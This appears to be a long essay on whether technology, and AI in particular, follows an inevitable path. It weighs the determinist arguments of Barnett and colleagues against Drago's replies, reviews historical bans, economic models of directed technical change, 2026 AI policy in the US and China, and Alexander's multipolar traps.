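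In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political scientist Langdon Winner examined how people might lose control of technology even though machines have no will of their own. He wanted to replace the usual question "Who governs?" with "What governs?", according to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. One of his answers was "technological drift", which The Society Pages explains as a gradual commitment to systems whose side effects nobody planned. Another was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to fit the tools they have. For example, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may end up teaching only what such tests can measure.

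In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly recast the warning as mostly good news. He called the whole interconnected system of technology the "technium" and argued that it has tendencies of its own, such as growing more complex and diverse. He thought somebody was bound to invent the light bulb, though not necessarily Edison's version. He examined historical bans and concluded that they mostly just postponed the technologies. Of these writers, he is the closest to e/acc, but he still thought people could influence the form technology takes, and he admired the Amish for deciding together which machines to accept.

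### What "determined" can mean

These writers did not all make the same claim. In an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of determinism.

- In the normative sense, a society lets efficiency and productivity crowd out its other standards. Much of Ellul's argument fits here, and people could in principle change their standards.
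- In the unintended-consequences sense, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control. Winner's technological drift is an example. But an outcome that nobody can predict may still depend on what people choose.
- In the nomological, or law-like, sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.

Bimber thought only the nomological sense should be called technological determinism. E/acc's argument also requires this sense when bayeslord says the process is built into how the universe operates. Evidence that people often value efficiency too highly, or fail to foresee side effects, doesn't establish determinism in this sense.

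### How competition could force the result

Allan Dafoe, who now leads frontier safety and governance work at Google DeepMind, tried to explain how technology could constrain people without having a will. In a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, he noted that scholars who study inventions up close tend to find people arguing and making choices, while scholars who study whole civilizations find long trends that nobody seems to have chosen. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared these scales to ripples and tides in the sea. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples, but someone who notices that the water rises with the Moon has also found a real pattern, even if nobody can explain it yet.

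Dafoe's explanation is economic and military competition. A new technology "merely opens the door", in his phrase, by giving every group an option. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, its rivals have to adopt it too or risk losing resources, territory or independence. After enough rounds of this, nearly all the surviving groups use the technology, including many that would have preferred a world without it.

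His main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century, its Tokugawa rulers brought gunmaking under central control, and by his account they paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the skill was lost. Some historians think he overstates the loss, since many old guns remained in the country. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government began industrializing as fast as it could.

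Japan's experience is good evidence that competition can harm a country that refuses a technology. But the harm took more than 200 years to come, partly because the sea protected Japan, and it required a rival that had gone ahead. If every serious rival holds back, none is put at a disadvantage, although each may be tempted to cheat. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which gives societies somewhat more room to choose.

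### Did anyone choose the telephone?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The essay defends at length what e/acc authors mostly just assert, though it doesn't mention e/acc and the three don't speak for the movement. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

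The essay argues that people can't choose the order in which they discover technologies, and that they can't permanently refuse one that offers a large and quick advantage. It concludes that AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable. It also argues that such AI is desirable, so people should speed up its development.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered each claim. He named the position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Drago's company is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users.

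Barnett and colleagues start with inventions that more than one person made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for very similar telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought independent discovery by more than one person was the normal pattern in science.

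These examples show that no single inventor was essential, but they are much weaker evidence about whole societies. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, and both lived in countries where a cheap way to make aluminium would earn a fortune. Whittle and von Ohain both lived in countries that were rearming. Two people who face the same incentives may well invent the same thing, but we can't infer from this what they would have invented under different incentives.

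Frequent multiple discoveries also don't mean that people find everything. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. So about 42 percent of the apples found are multiple discoveries, even though more than a third of all the apples go unfound.

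A determinist can reply that the men will reach again. After five rounds, only about seven apples would remain untouched. That is a good argument that people eventually discover most of what they look for. But the order of discovery would still depend partly on luck, and nobody would find the apples on a tree that everyone had decided to leave alone.

The essay applies the argument to AI by estimating that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. Dafoe similarly argues that some of the main ideas behind neural networks weren't practical until computing became cheap, at which point any doctoral student could have tried them. Drago replies that people made choices that caused modern AI to arrive sooner. Google published its research on the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began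 as a nonprofit funded by donors who didn't expect a return. Cheap computing probably limits how late a breakthrough can come, but a few years either way could matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly.

### The Aztecs and the wheel

The essay's other historical evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although their ancestors had been separated from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but work in much the same way. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

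The similarities are real, but the categories are very broad. Spain also had steel, ocean-going ships and guns, so two societies can share everything on the list and still differ in ways that help decide which conquers the other.

Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that they could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. This isn't conclusive, because a cart is not much use on a steep mountain path, and a determinist can say that wheels weren't worth using there.

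His examples of lost technologies are stronger. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and he says that nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders later forgot how to make Roman concrete. If useful inventions can disappear for a thousand years or more, societies don't all move through the same technologies in the same order.

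Determinists sometimes dismiss such cases as irrelevant to truly technological civilizations. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, points out that this can easily become circular. If only societies with monuments, roads and standing armies count as civilizations, then all civilizations have them by definition. The surviving evidence is also lopsided. In the second century AD, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and nothing remains.

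However, there is a reasonable argument for giving modern cases more weight. *No True Scotland* quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner said that technology follows a more predictable path under capitalism, where an "economic force field" guides its use. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, because a modern car company could not ignore a useful machine for centuries the way an ancient society with few competitors could.

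### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The essay's most useful idea is that people can more easily limit a technology when it has substitutes. Barnett and colleagues say that limits on nuclear power are weak evidence that people control technology, because they can get electricity from coal, gas or hydropower instead. Nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else comes close to their power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

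Drago objects that the essay's claim narrows without acknowledgment. The essay first claims that technologies emerge almost as soon as they become possible, but later claims this only of technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He adds that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable if any technology people successfully refuse counts as not decisive simply because they refused it. The objection is fair, and a determinist could answer it only by specifying, before looking at what happened, how large an advantage must be to count as decisive.

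Governments have also controlled nuclear weapons more than the essay suggests. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within a decade or so, but more than sixty years later only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Many countries did rely on an American promise of protection, which was a kind of substitute for having their own weapons. Nobody prevented the technology from existing, but governments greatly affected how many countries had it and what they did with it.

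The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more generally that determinists assume humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. A civilization that could act deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. One critic replied that becoming such a civilization might take centuries, while AI may change the world within decades. That seems right about full coordination, but a few governments can agree on a rule without it.

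Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, using the example of cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone. They conclude that AI that replaces people will eventually outcompete AI that helps them. Drago answers that tools that help people are more useful today, would have an enormous number of customers, and could become cheaper with scale, as solar panels did. He admits he can't guarantee this will work. If robots become better and cheaper at every task, competition alone will favour them, and keeping people in work would require laws or customers who prefer people.

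The other claims don't imply that full automation is desirable, since something can be both inevitable and terrible. Barnett and colleagues argue for its desirability separately, pointing to material abundance, cures that extend life and the possible end of chronic pain. Drago replies that people who no longer had any economic value would depend on the generosity of whoever controlled the machines.

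### Five attempts at restraint

Whether people have stopped a technology depends on whether stopping it means preventing it from existing, delaying it, or changing its form. The table shows what happened in five cases.

| Technology | Restraint | What changed | Close substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | National bans, mostly after 1997 | Existence so far, with no confirmed birth | Fertility treatment, for most would-be parents |
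| Recombinant DNA | Partial pause in 1974, US rules in 1976 | Timing slightly, and form | None for most of the research |
| Biological weapons | US renunciation in 1969, treaty in 1972 | Existence in the US arsenal, but not in the Soviet one | Nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear power | Stricter rules and local opposition from the 1970s, closures in some countries | Timing and scale | Coal and gas |
| Strong encryption | US export controls, largely lifted in 2000 | Timing and form | None |

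Human cloning is the hardest case for the determinists. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle. Barnett and colleagues reply that a clone takes decades to grow up, so countries that abstain have hardly had time to fall behind their competitors. They may be right, but the restraint has lasted nearly thirty years, and a delay that long would be very valuable to someone who wants time to make AI safe.

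The pause on recombinant DNA was much shorter. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. As the dangers came to seem smaller than feared, the US government relaxed its rules, and in 1982 it approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause worked partly because only a few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on government grants. Researchers also expected to start again soon, so they had little reason to cheat.

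Biological weapons show how badly a ban can fail. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Yet the United States did not suffer the harm one might expect from Dafoe's mechanism. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield. So a country can sometimes give up a weapon safely even if its main rival cheats, though probably not if the weapon would win a war.

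Nuclear power turned out very differently in neighbouring countries. France decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly, and they now supply about two-thirds of its electricity. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. In the United States, new orders nearly stopped in the 1970s, and rising costs were a major reason, but it still has more reactors than any other country. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that fossil fuels made it easy to forgo nuclear power, but coal smoke kills a great many people, so choosing fossil fuels instead had serious consequences. Andreessen would have to agree, since he complains that governments effectively outlawed nuclear fission.

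Encryption is the determinists' best example. The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read messages, but hardly anyone wanted it. The controls failed because anybody could copy the software at almost no cost. But they did lead companies to build deliberately weak versions for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use this weak encryption.

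Five cases are too few to establish a law, and people have written more about famous bans than about quietly abandoned projects. Still, the cases mostly support Barnett and colleagues on whether a technology comes to exist. Where people did without one for decades, they had a substitute or would have gained little from it in the short term. The cases don't support the stronger claim that the same technologies arrive in roughly the same way whatever people choose. Even without a substitute, rules changed how biologists worked and which encryption people used.

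Advanced AI promises quick gains and has no obvious substitute, so a permanent worldwide ban would be very hard to maintain. A delay or a set of safety rules is more plausible. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a copied program. But a finished model is a file, and if someone publishes or steals it, controlling it becomes much more like controlling encryption.

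### Why hurry the inevitable?

The essay closes with the question "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and a notice that Mechanize is hiring software engineers. Drago finds this revealing because nobody would need to help bring about full automation if it were certain. Marx similarly called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and Calvin preached constantly to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. E/acc has the same difficulty, since there is little reason to campaign against opponents who can't succeed.

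Accelerationists can believe that AI will come anyway and still campaign very hard for it without contradicting themselves, if they think its timing is still open. Marx made a similar argument in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but "can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Andreessen's point that delay leads to deaths would then still apply. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, and bringing it forward by a month would save about half a million lives.

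But this answer removes most of inevitability's force as an argument against steering, because if people can change when a technology arrives, they can use the time to prepare for it. Dafoe points out that if someone had invented the seat belt before the car, drivers would have had it from the start instead of decades later. By the same arithmetic, with about eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. Neither determinism nor the knowledge problem helps us judge whether a delay would reduce the risk that much.

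The answer also depends on how easily others could replace the accelerationists. Barnett and colleagues say that if they don't build fully autonomous AI, others will. If others would build it at almost the same time, Mechanize saves very few lives by going first, and its engineers could do something else without much loss. But if Mechanize can bring full automation forward by several years, a fairly small group can greatly change the timing. Governments have far more power than one start-up, so presumably they can change it too.

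## Can societies choose the direction of AI?

Governments can hurry or delay a technology, but steering also means choosing between kinds of technology, such as AI that helps nurses and AI that replaces them. Economists who study directed technical change hold that prices, market size and policy decide which kinds people invent. Effective accelerationists share the theory's premise that inventors go where they expect to make a profit. If that premise is right, anything that changes where the profits are will change what people invent. Governments change profits all the time through taxes, grants and purchases, often without thinking about technology.

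### What attracts inventors

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing influences on what inventors create. Scarce goods fetch high prices, which makes it profitable to invent tools for producing them. But abundant workers and materials provide a larger market for tools that use them. Which influence is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily people can replace one input with another. When substitution is easy, scarcity raises prices very little, so market size has the stronger influence.

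Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, added the knowledge that earlier inventors left behind, and applied the theory to pollution. In their model, researchers choose between clean technology, such as solar power, and dirty technology, such as coal. They compare the profits they expect from each:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

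The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η is the chance that a project succeeds, and p is the price of the sector's output. L is the number of workers in the sector, who need machines and so make up the inventor's market. A is the level the technology has already reached, and α is the share of income that goes to machines. Researchers choose clean technology if the ratio is above 1. The formula leaves out the harm from pollution because nobody charges the polluter for it.

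Suppose dirty technology starts at 100 and clean technology at 50, projects in both are equally likely to succeed, and the field that researchers choose improves by 10 percent a year. If α is one third and the elasticity of substitution is 2.5, the price and market effects cancel, so the ratio is 50/100, or one half. All researchers therefore work on dirty technology, which widens the gap and strengthens the incentive to choose it again next year.

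A government can reverse this by slightly more than doubling the profits from clean research. The required subsidy shrinks as clean technology catches up. After eight years, clean technology has reached 107, and researchers prefer it without a subsidy. The table shows the results in year 20 for an economy whose output starts at 150.

| Length of subsidy | Dirty technology | Clean technology | Total output |
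|---|---|---|---|
| None | 673 | 50 | 723 |
| 5 years | 418 | 81 | 498 |
| 8 years | 100 | 336 | 436 |

Without a subsidy, dirty production grows more than eightfold in 20 years. With eight years of subsidy, it falls by half because buyers switch to the clean alternative. Five years of subsidy sacrifices a lot of output and achieves much less, because researchers go back to dirty technology as soon as the subsidy ends. If the government starts five years late, the subsidy has to last 13 years instead of eight.

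An accelerationist will point to the last column, where the eight-year subsidy leaves output 40 percent lower in year 20. Growth then continues at the old rate, but the economy stays about seven years behind where it would have been. Whether that loss is justified depends on the damage from pollution, which the column leaves out. In the full model, growth without any policy ends in an environmental disaster.

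Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a tax on pollution with a subsidy for clean research. In one of their simulations, a government that relied on the tax alone had to start with a rate 40 times higher than if it used both. A temporary subsidy is enough only if clean and dirty products are close substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently, and if they are complements, the government can avoid disaster only by stopping growth.

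### Fuel prices and car patents

Energy provides the best evidence for the theory because its price varies widely for reasons that individual inventors can't control. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews this research and finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. For example, innovation mostly made air conditioners cheaper to buy when energy prices were stable, but made them use less electricity after oil prices rose in the 1970s.

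Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied the car industry across 80 countries, using patents from about 3,400 firms and individual inventors. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Oil costs much the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ widely, so a firm that sold mostly in Europe faced higher fuel prices than one that sold mostly in the United States, wherever its laboratories were. Aghion and colleagues estimated the fuel price each firm faced from the countries where it had previously taken out patents.

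A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue what they had done before, as the model predicts. In a simulation, fuel prices about 40 percent above their 2005 level would have let clean patents overtake dirty ones in roughly 15 years. Patents are an imperfect measure, since many never lead to a car on the market. But the results make it hard to argue that technology follows a path that prices and policy can't alter.

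### Solar panels and computers

Solar power shows what large-scale government support can do. The cost of solar panels fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed roughly 60 percent of the fall to private research, larger factories and learning on the job. Companies did these things because the market was growing, largely thanks to governments in Japan, Germany and elsewhere that paid people to install panels. Publicly funded research accounted for much of the rest.

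A German law of 2000 guaranteed a price for 20 years to anyone who supplied solar electricity to the grid. The law favoured solar power but left buyers to choose the panels. The United States later guaranteed a $535 million loan to one company, Solyndra, which made unusual cylindrical panels and went bankrupt in 2011 when ordinary ones became cheaper. A government evidently needs to know much less to create a market than to choose which company will succeed in it. Even so, German electricity customers have paid well over €100 billion for their country's approach.

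Governments, and especially armies, also did a great deal to develop computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit American firms produced, mainly for missiles and the Apollo programme. By 1968 the average price had fallen from $50 to a little over $2, and private customers were buying most of the circuits.

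AI research depended on public money for decades. From the early 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie that led the field. In Britain, a critical official report in 1973 led to deep cuts that set research back for years. A Canadian institute with public funding began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in 2004, when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end. But DARPA also spent about $1 billion on a programme launched in 1983 that fell far short of the machine intelligence it promised. And the graphics chips that made Hinton's approach practical came from companies selling to video game players.

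This history undermines the idea that AI development was purely private and that officials are only now starting to disturb it, though it doesn't establish that AI would never have arrived without governments. Public grants have much less influence than they used to. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion on computing about every nine days. Governments can now affect AI more through taxes, purchases and rules than through grants.

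### The wrong kind of AI

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied the theory to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). Automation moves tasks from people to machines, but technology can also create tasks for people, as computers created work for programmers. AI could do either. For example, a school could use it to find out what each pupil has misunderstood, and might then want more teachers to give individual help. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that companies invest too much in replacing workers, including in "so-so" automation that removes jobs while barely raising productivity.

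One reason is tax. With Andrea Manera, they estimated that American taxes took at least a quarter of the return to labour in the 2010s but only about 5 to 10 percent of the return to equipment and software. Suppose an employer pays $100 for a job and the worker keeps $75 after tax. A machine that can do the same job costs $80 plus $4 in tax. The employer saves $16 by buying the machine, but it uses $80 of resources to replace someone willing to work for $75, so society loses $5. The tax policy therefore steers technology, although nobody intended it to.

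Acemoglu and Simon Johnson widened the argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology over the past thousand years. They argue that higher productivity does not automatically benefit workers. In the early Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose for decades while wages barely rose. Workers gained later, in their account, because they won political power and because newer technologies such as the railways created many kinds of work. They propose more equal taxes on labour and machines, public money for tools that help workers, and a tax on digital advertising. But British wages were rising by the 1850s, before most working men could vote and before trade unions had secure legal protection, so growth itself may explain more of workers' gains than they suggest.

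Instead of steering technology, a society could let it develop in whatever way is most productive and then compensate the losers. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examine this option in *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper they first drafted around 2020. Suppose one invention would give owners $100 million and cost workers $20 million, while another would give each group $30 million. If the government can transfer money without losing any, it should prefer the first. It can move $50 million from owners to workers, which leaves owners with a gain of $50 million and workers with a gain of $30 million. But if half of every transfer is lost to administration and avoidance, giving workers $50 million uses up the owners' entire $100 million gain, so the second invention is better. So the case for steering is stronger where redistribution works badly. Korinek and Stiglitz add that if machines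 eventually make labour worth very little, steering technology toward jobs becomes less useful and redistribution matters more.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor distinguish five kinds of technical change and conclude that only one, the creation of new tasks for human experts, reliably helps workers. Even a tool that makes people more productive can reduce employment. If translators become twice as fast and customers want only 50% more translation, a quarter of the translators are no longer needed.

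### Can governments aim well enough?

It is hard to know which AI to support if the goal is to help workers rather than replace them. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, yet the number of American tellers didn't collapse for decades, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied software that suggested replies to customer service workers, using data on about 5,000 of them. Workers with the software resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and beginners gained most. The software seems good for workers, but the company could use the same records of successful conversations that trained it to build a system that answers customers by itself.

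Hayek objected that officials lack the knowledge to direct an economy. This is a strong objection to a ministry that labels each AI product good or bad for workers, but a much weaker one to taxing labour and software equally, which removes a distortion without requiring anyone to forecast which products will succeed. A government can also pay for results it already wants, such as better teaching in poor schools, and leave the design to competing suppliers.

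Lobbying is harder to deal with. The United States has supported corn ethanol for decades, partly because the policy is popular with farmers, although its environmental benefits are doubtful. AI companies have far more money than corn growers, and they could easily describe whatever they already sell as helpful to workers and collect the subsidy. Setting an end date in advance would help, since the theory often requires only temporary support, but companies will lobby to extend the subsidy. Leaving the existing tax rules alone wouldn't avoid lobbying either, because those who benefit from the rules lobby to keep them.

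Foreign competition affects subsidies and restrictions differently. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues modeled two regions and found that environmental regulation in the rich North alone might avert a global disaster if clean and dirty products were close enough substitutes. Something similar happened with solar power. Once German subsidies had helped make panels cheap, countries that cared little about the climate bought them to save money. If one country made AI that helps nurses cheap and effective, hospitals elsewhere would presumably want it. But a country that only restricts its own AI gives others no reason to follow, and may lose customers to them. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) expects American limits on new models to help Chinese companies for this reason.

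AI's generality is a bigger problem for the theory. Subsidies can change the long-run path in the model because research on solar panels does little to improve coal plants. But the same language model can assist a lawyer or replace one. If subsidized research improves both kinds of technology by the same percentage, their ratio stays at one half. Researchers would then return to the more profitable kind when the subsidy ends, so steering would have to be permanent.

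This objection is weaker for the products that companies build on top of general models. A tool for nurses needs medical data, a design that suits hospital wards, and staff who know how to use it. Most of that wouldn't help someone trying to run a ward without nurses. Steering is therefore more likely to have lasting effects on these products than on the training of general models. But if the founders of Mechanize are right that full automation will eventually beat every tool that needs a person, any head start for such tools will last only until then.

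### What governments did in 2026

Meanwhile, governments had started to intervene in AI for reasons largely unrelated to jobs. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

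The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licence for new models, but the government can still use other powers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

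OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and got approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Two cases in one month don't prove that every future model will need permission, but a company would be taking a risk if it ignored the next request.

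These measures changed who could use the models and when, and how Anthropic deals with the government. The company promised federal testers earlier access to important models, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. But the models came back with their main abilities intact. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a return to much the same position as before the government stepped in. The episode did not make it more profitable to build AI that helps workers.

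The government has also made it hard for companies to respond to its wishes. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as unknown. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Secret rules can delay a release, but they give researchers very little idea of what to work on, whereas a published test would give developers a reason to invent safer models that pass it.

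American policy on chips has been clearer, though it changed direction during the year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In May, the bureau confirmed that companies based in China also need licensed chips for their operations abroad (Tolomia, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent time on chips owned by other companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

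According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The controls are meant to hold China back, but they may also have steered its researchers toward more efficient AI, because scarce chips give them more reason to do more with each one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on chips that Nvidia had limited to comply with American rules, and its engineers wrote software to get around the slow connections between them. Cheaper training is valuable to everybody, so they might have done some of this anyway.

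China steers AI more openly. Since 2023 it has required companies to get security assessments for public chatbots, including checks for politically forbidden content. A national plan from 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement doesn't bind developers until the government turns it into rules, but the older measures already affect what Chinese chatbots can discuss and how quickly businesses adopt AI.

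The United States has said less about what AI should be for, but its tax law still influences how AI is used. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Employers can also deduct wages, but they pay payroll tax on wages and not on machines.

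## Is the same process a trap for those who compete in it?

A country that taxes machines as heavily as wages may lose factories to one that doesn't. If every country fears this, all of them may keep a tax system that none would have chosen. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described many situations like this, which he calls multipolar traps. Each competitor acts in its own interest, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to refrain.

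Alexander's picture of history is close to e/acc's. In both, nobody is in charge, the most competitive companies and societies grow, and the rest copy them or disappear. But Alexander dreads the result, and calls the process Moloch, after the god who devours people in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an empty island and have time to make art. As they multiply, food runs short, and rats that still spend time on art leave fewer offspring than rats that only look for food. Eventually no rat makes art, and the rats are no better fed for having given it up.

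### A thousand fish farms

The essay's clearest example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), an older text that Alexander reposted that year. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month to run.

| Farms without a filter | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without a filter | Total for the lake |
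|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

The FAQ's figures are right, apart from a small error. It gives the gain from disconnecting a filter as $300, but the farm's own waste costs it $1, so the gain is $299. The other 999 farms lose $999 between them. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned at the start, yet any of them would lose another $299 by switching its filter back on.

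Alexander concludes that a voluntary pact would collapse, because each farmer does best by staying out while everyone else signs. But under the same assumptions, a smaller pact could survive. If 301 farms filter and the rest don't, the 301 earn $1 each and the others earn $301 each. The members earn very little, but still more than the zero they would earn if no one filtered. If they all know that the pact will collapse when anyone leaves, none of them gains by leaving.

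### What turns competition into a trap

The lake is a trap because the farmers don't pay for the harm they do. A fee of more than $299 a month on unfiltered farms would make filtering cheaper. The authority wouldn't need to know the exact damage, only to be confident that it exceeded the cost of the filters.

Enforceable contracts could also work. The farmers could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all thousand sign, with a $300 monthly penalty for breaking it. Nobody could then profit by staying out while the others filter, because staying out cancels the deal. This requires a court and a way to inspect filters, but no ruler. One stubborn farmer could still block the agreement or demand a bribe to sign.

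The farmers' financial slack also matters. They don't take each other's customers, so a farmer who keeps the filter on earns less but still makes a profit until 700 others have disconnected. If every farm owed the bank $650 a month, those who kept the filter on would start missing payments after only 51 had disconnected. Competition would then force out the farmers who would have behaved well, as well as tempting them to disconnect.

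A reply to Alexander, *slaying alexanders moloch*, argues that most real situations are repeated, which makes cooperation much easier. On the lake, if everyone stopped filtering as soon as one farm did, a cheat would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in every month after that, so even an impatient farmer should keep filtering. But this threat is hard to believe, because the other 999 farmers would have to ruin themselves to punish a neighbour who costs each of them $1 a month. It would be more believable with only five farms.

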